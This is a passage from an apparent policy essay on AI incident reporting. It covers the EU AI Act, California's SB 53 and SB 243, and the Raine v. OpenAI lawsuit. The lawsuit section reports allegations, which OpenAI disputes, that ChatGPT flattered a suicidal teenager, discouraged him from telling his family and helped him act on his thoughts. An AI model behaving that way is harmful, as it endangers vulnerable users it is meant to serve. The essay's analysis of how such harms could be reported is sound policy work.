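The five-day category has no direct counterpart in Article 3(49) and is relevant to the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. They consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. The attack injured nobody, and it is debatable whether breaking into part of a company's infrastructure is serious harm to property.

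Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, after the disclosure, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

As the Code is worded, this duty could already cover discrimination involving one of these models, years before Article 73 applies to many hiring systems. But here too, the model's developer may not learn of the discrimination, because it rarely sees how an employer ranks applicants and the employer may not think to tell the developer.

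### What a rejected applicant can do

A rejected applicant cannot file an incident report under Article 73. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has infringed the AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act sets no deadline for resolving them.

An incident report describes a harm and its likely cause, and the provider can submit one without having broken any rule, whereas a complaint alleges that somebody broke the AI Act. Ethnic discrimination breaches equality law, but it does not by itself show that the provider neglected its duties under the Act, such as checking for bias. The applicant would need grounds for suspecting that the provider had neglected them, and may not be able to find out which company the provider is. Most of these duties do not apply to providers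 of hiring systems until December 2027.

A complaint can still lead to evidence that the applicant could not obtain alone. For systems under its authority, the AI Office may use its powers in response to a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. National equality bodies can also request documentation from market surveillance authorities, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. An applicant who suspects discrimination may do better to approach an equality body first, because it can request this documentation and also deal with the discrimination.

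### Vague terms and self-assessment

Companies object that they cannot build a reporting process around terms they do not understand. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, describes many terms in the definition as undefined or vague and reports broad industry criticism of the confusion this causes. The examples in the draft guidance partly address the problem, and the option of filing an incomplete first report makes uncertainty easier to manage. But some of the guidance's explanations add confusion. For instance, the amount of damage to property is "not decisive", yet it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Companies also reasonably object that "large scale" is unclear, although a specific number could just as easily increase the number of reportable cases as reduce it.

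In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding obligations in the rules for frontier models rest on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The concern applies at least as strongly to Article 73, where the provider assesses both the cause and the seriousness of an incident that could damage its business.

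The best reply is that any fast system has to begin with the provider, because the provider usually has the evidence. The Act also adds some checks by requiring deployers to alert the authorities themselves and by letting the AI Office inspect premises, demand access to systems and order companies to keep data. These powers are considerable, but officials need a reason to use them. In the hiring case, that reason would probably have to come from an employer willing to report that its own recruitment had been discriminatory.

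SB 53 would not require anyone to report the hiring system, even if it ran on a frontier model, because biased rankings alone fit none of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

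## Chatbot self-harm cases and the call to count everyday harms

A death is easier to recognise than a biased ranking, but software's part in it can be much harder to establish. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August.

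### What the family alleges and what OpenAI answers

In the initial complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents say their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. They allege that its replies discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts and helped him act on them, and that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. They blame design choices such as a memory for personal details, human-like expressions of empathy and a tendency to flatter users. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

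OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, the company said the chatbot directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and three weeks later added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

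Neither side presents him as free of earlier risk. The complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides disagree about whether the conversations made the difference, and the numbers they cite don't settle this. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as their son did, but a message urging someone to call a crisis line may also mention suicide. OpenAI's count of 100 referrals doesn't show what ChatGPT said in between.

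In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December 1. KQED's recent report on the San Francisco proceedings, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, says it is still an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible.

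### One death under three definitions

Under the OECD's definitions, the death is a serious AI incident if the use of ChatGPT led to it, even indirectly, and is not an AI incident otherwise. The OECD's reporting form lets a submitter call the system a contributing factor, so a parent could file a report without claiming ChatGPT was the only cause. Replies like those in the complaint might also count as a serious AI hazard, whatever the court decides, if they could plausibly lead to another death.

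The EU's definition also covers a single death. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, causation depends on whether the harm would probably have occurred anyway, which is close to what the two sides in California dispute. But a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not require its provider to report. The separate reporting duty for the most capable models is more likely to apply, but it began only after Adam Raine died, and providers of models already on the market by then, such as GPT-4o, which he used, have until August 2027 to comply.

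SB 53 did not exist when he died either, and it would probably not have covered his death. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The loss-of-control category does cover a single death, and a lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control if it breaks its developer's own rules on self-harm. But the parents allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", which would weaken that argument. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot confirm that it was a frontier model.

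### Why advocates want these harms counted

Researchers in AI ethics were calling for attention to AI's existing harms before any of these lawsuits. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems because of their future risks. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that AI was already harming people, for example through exploitative labour practices, and that regulators should concentrate on the companies responsible.

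Consumer advocates now say much the same about chatbots. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes the harms in the Raine case as current and systemic, and attributes them to design features that many chatbots share and to companies racing for market dominance. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, makes a similar argument in announcing three more lawsuits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Both organisations have a stake in the litigation, since Tech Justice Law helps represent the Raines and the Center for Humane Technology advised the family's lawyers. Their accounts of individual cases are therefore allegations, but the argument for counting such cases doesn't depend on any one lawsuit succeeding.

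Part of that argument is that a child in distress or a rejected job applicant has little influence over a technology company and usually cannot see how its product works. The other part is that a family that loses someone cannot tell whether its experience was isolated or part of a pattern. If ten families reported similar conversations with the same version of a chatbot, an investigator could test that version.

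At present, such cases become public mainly through the press and the courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against the company on two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, but also the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. These officials evidently consider both everyday harms and loss of control worth pursuing.

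Lawsuits are a slow and patchy way to learn about harm. The Raines sued more than four months after their son's death, and many families never find a lawyer or don't want one. Voluntary reporting by companies doesn't make up for this. According to CalMatters, only three of 13 AI companies in a Stanford study regularly reported incidents.

The same article describes critics' complaints that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover disinformation, environmental damage, or AI's potential to perpetuate racism and sexism. It also leaves out systems that governments use to score people, which can lead to people being refused services. These complaints are a little unfair to SB 53, because legislators wrote it with disasters in mind. They are a better objection to treating SB 53 reports as a general record of the harm that AI does in California.

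### How many reports there would be

The most obvious objection to counting everyday harms is the number of reports it could produce. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in September 2025, according to the Center for Humane Technology, so roughly 1.05 million people a week would have such conversations. If each of them generated one report and an official spent ten minutes on it, a week's reports would take 175,000 hours to read, which is full-time work for almost 4,400 people.

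OpenAI's percentage, however, covers conversations about suicide whether they make things worse, change nothing or persuade someone to call for help. A duty to report only deaths would produce far fewer reports. California records roughly 4,000 suicides a year, so even if all of those people had confided in a chatbot, the state would receive about 80 reports a week. Including non-fatal injuries would multiply that number several times, which is a reason to begin with deaths.

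Officials might also miss a grave warning among hundreds of minor ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, proposes a government system for reporting *adverse events*, a term from medicine for harmful or unintended outcomes. It recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly inclusive criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". Officials would then review the reports regularly and revise the criteria.

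Supporters of SB 53's high thresholds can cite that advice, but it doesn't require a minimum number of victims. Suicides that follow conversations with a chatbot about self-harm are also a narrow category. Bommasani and colleagues give material harm to life, physical property or financial interests as examples of what a system might cover. They also want reports to go to agencies with the relevant expertise. A health department could read the reports on self-harm, leaving Cal OES to handle cyberattacks and escaped models.

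Reviewing reports would still cost money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years running its mandatory reporting scheme, although they think the benefits probably far exceed the costs. A state that required reports without hiring people to read them would gain very little.

### Unverified reports and the drug regulator's experience

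Some of the people who blame a chatbot for harm will be mistaken, and a few will be lying. Drug regulators have the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts reports of suspected side effects from patients, relatives and health professionals, and requires manufacturers to pass on the reports they receive. It doesn't require proof that the drug caused the reaction. FDA staff look for reactions that are reported more often than expected for a particular drug, then investigate using better evidence, such as medical records.

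The FDA cannot calculate from these reports how common a side effect is. Many patients never report one, two people may report the same case, and news coverage can prompt a burst of reports. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. A public reporting system for chatbots would share these weaknesses with the existing incident databases.

An AI developer knows how many people use each version of its chatbot. Investigators with those numbers could compare reports of harm per million users before and after an update. A sudden rise would not prove that the update was dangerous, since publicity might explain it, but it would give investigators a reason to look at the logs.

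Causation is harder to establish in any single case. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, around 63,000 people in a group of 700 million would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population, so this figure is rough, but some people will die soon after using a chatbot that did them no harm. Others may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to get help, and they will not appear in any incident report.

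An incident system can handle this by recording a suspected link and leaving researchers and courts to judge whether it is real. Reports should not have to meet the legal test in the Raine case, because the developer may have replaced the model several times by the time a court has applied that test.

### Families know the outcome, and companies hold the logs

The Raines say that OpenAI's role in their son's death would have stayed hidden if they had not searched his devices. Another family might never suspect a connection if their child had deleted the conversations or if they could not unlock the child's phone.

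OpenAI had Adam Raine's conversations throughout. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, its automated moderation flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The company could also have compared his account with others, which no family can do. These flags are fallible, though. His parents allege that a photograph he uploaded on the day he died, which they regard as clear evidence of danger, scored 0% for self-harm.

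A company usually doesn't know what happened to the user. Someone who stops using a chatbot may have died or switched to another one. The company's logs and the relatives' information are therefore of limited use until someone puts them together. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. This would help in self-harm cases because a parent could report the death, and the developer would then have to preserve the logs and disclose which model was involved and what its safeguards did.

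Companies may not report willingly. Bommasani and colleagues observe that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and that reporting systems work best when those who report share an interest in fixing the problem. A company facing 33 lawsuits has an obvious reason not to link its product to another death. They mention a safe harbour as one remedy, which would protect those who report from certain penalties. Lawmakers could shield a company from fines for incidents it reports promptly while keeping a family's right to sue.

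Privacy may be the hardest constraint. Few people would confide in a chatbot they expected to alert the authorities, and some of the others might then confide in nobody. A duty to report that begins only after a death or serious injury avoids most of that problem. The first report could also leave out names and transcripts, and give only the model version, the number of flags and the safeguards that operated. Even so, an age and a date might identify someone in a small town, so officials would have to be careful about what they published.

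### A separate law for companion chatbots

Legislators can also write a separate law for each kind of harm. California did this for chatbots with SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers *companion chatbots*, AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes some bots, such as those used only for customer service. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it arguably includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

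As signed, SB 243 requires an operator to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information. The office must post the data from them online, which makes these reports more open than those under SB 53.

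But they will not count deaths or injuries. If a case like Adam Raine's occurred today, the yearly total might include the 100 or more times OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help, but not his death. A rise in referrals could also mean more users in distress, better detection or simply more users.

SB 243 gives the public no way to file an incident report. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, but they first have to find out what happened. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users but not a yearly report.

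California has since gone further to protect children from technology, with Newsom signing 13 bills in September 2026, according to Kuang. Such laws can require safeguards before anyone is hurt, without officials having to determine what caused a particular death. But each covers only the harms and people that legislators thought to include. SB 243's yearly count does not include the psychosis that Hill and Works allege, whereas a general reporting system for adverse events could accept reports of it before anyone had written a law about it.
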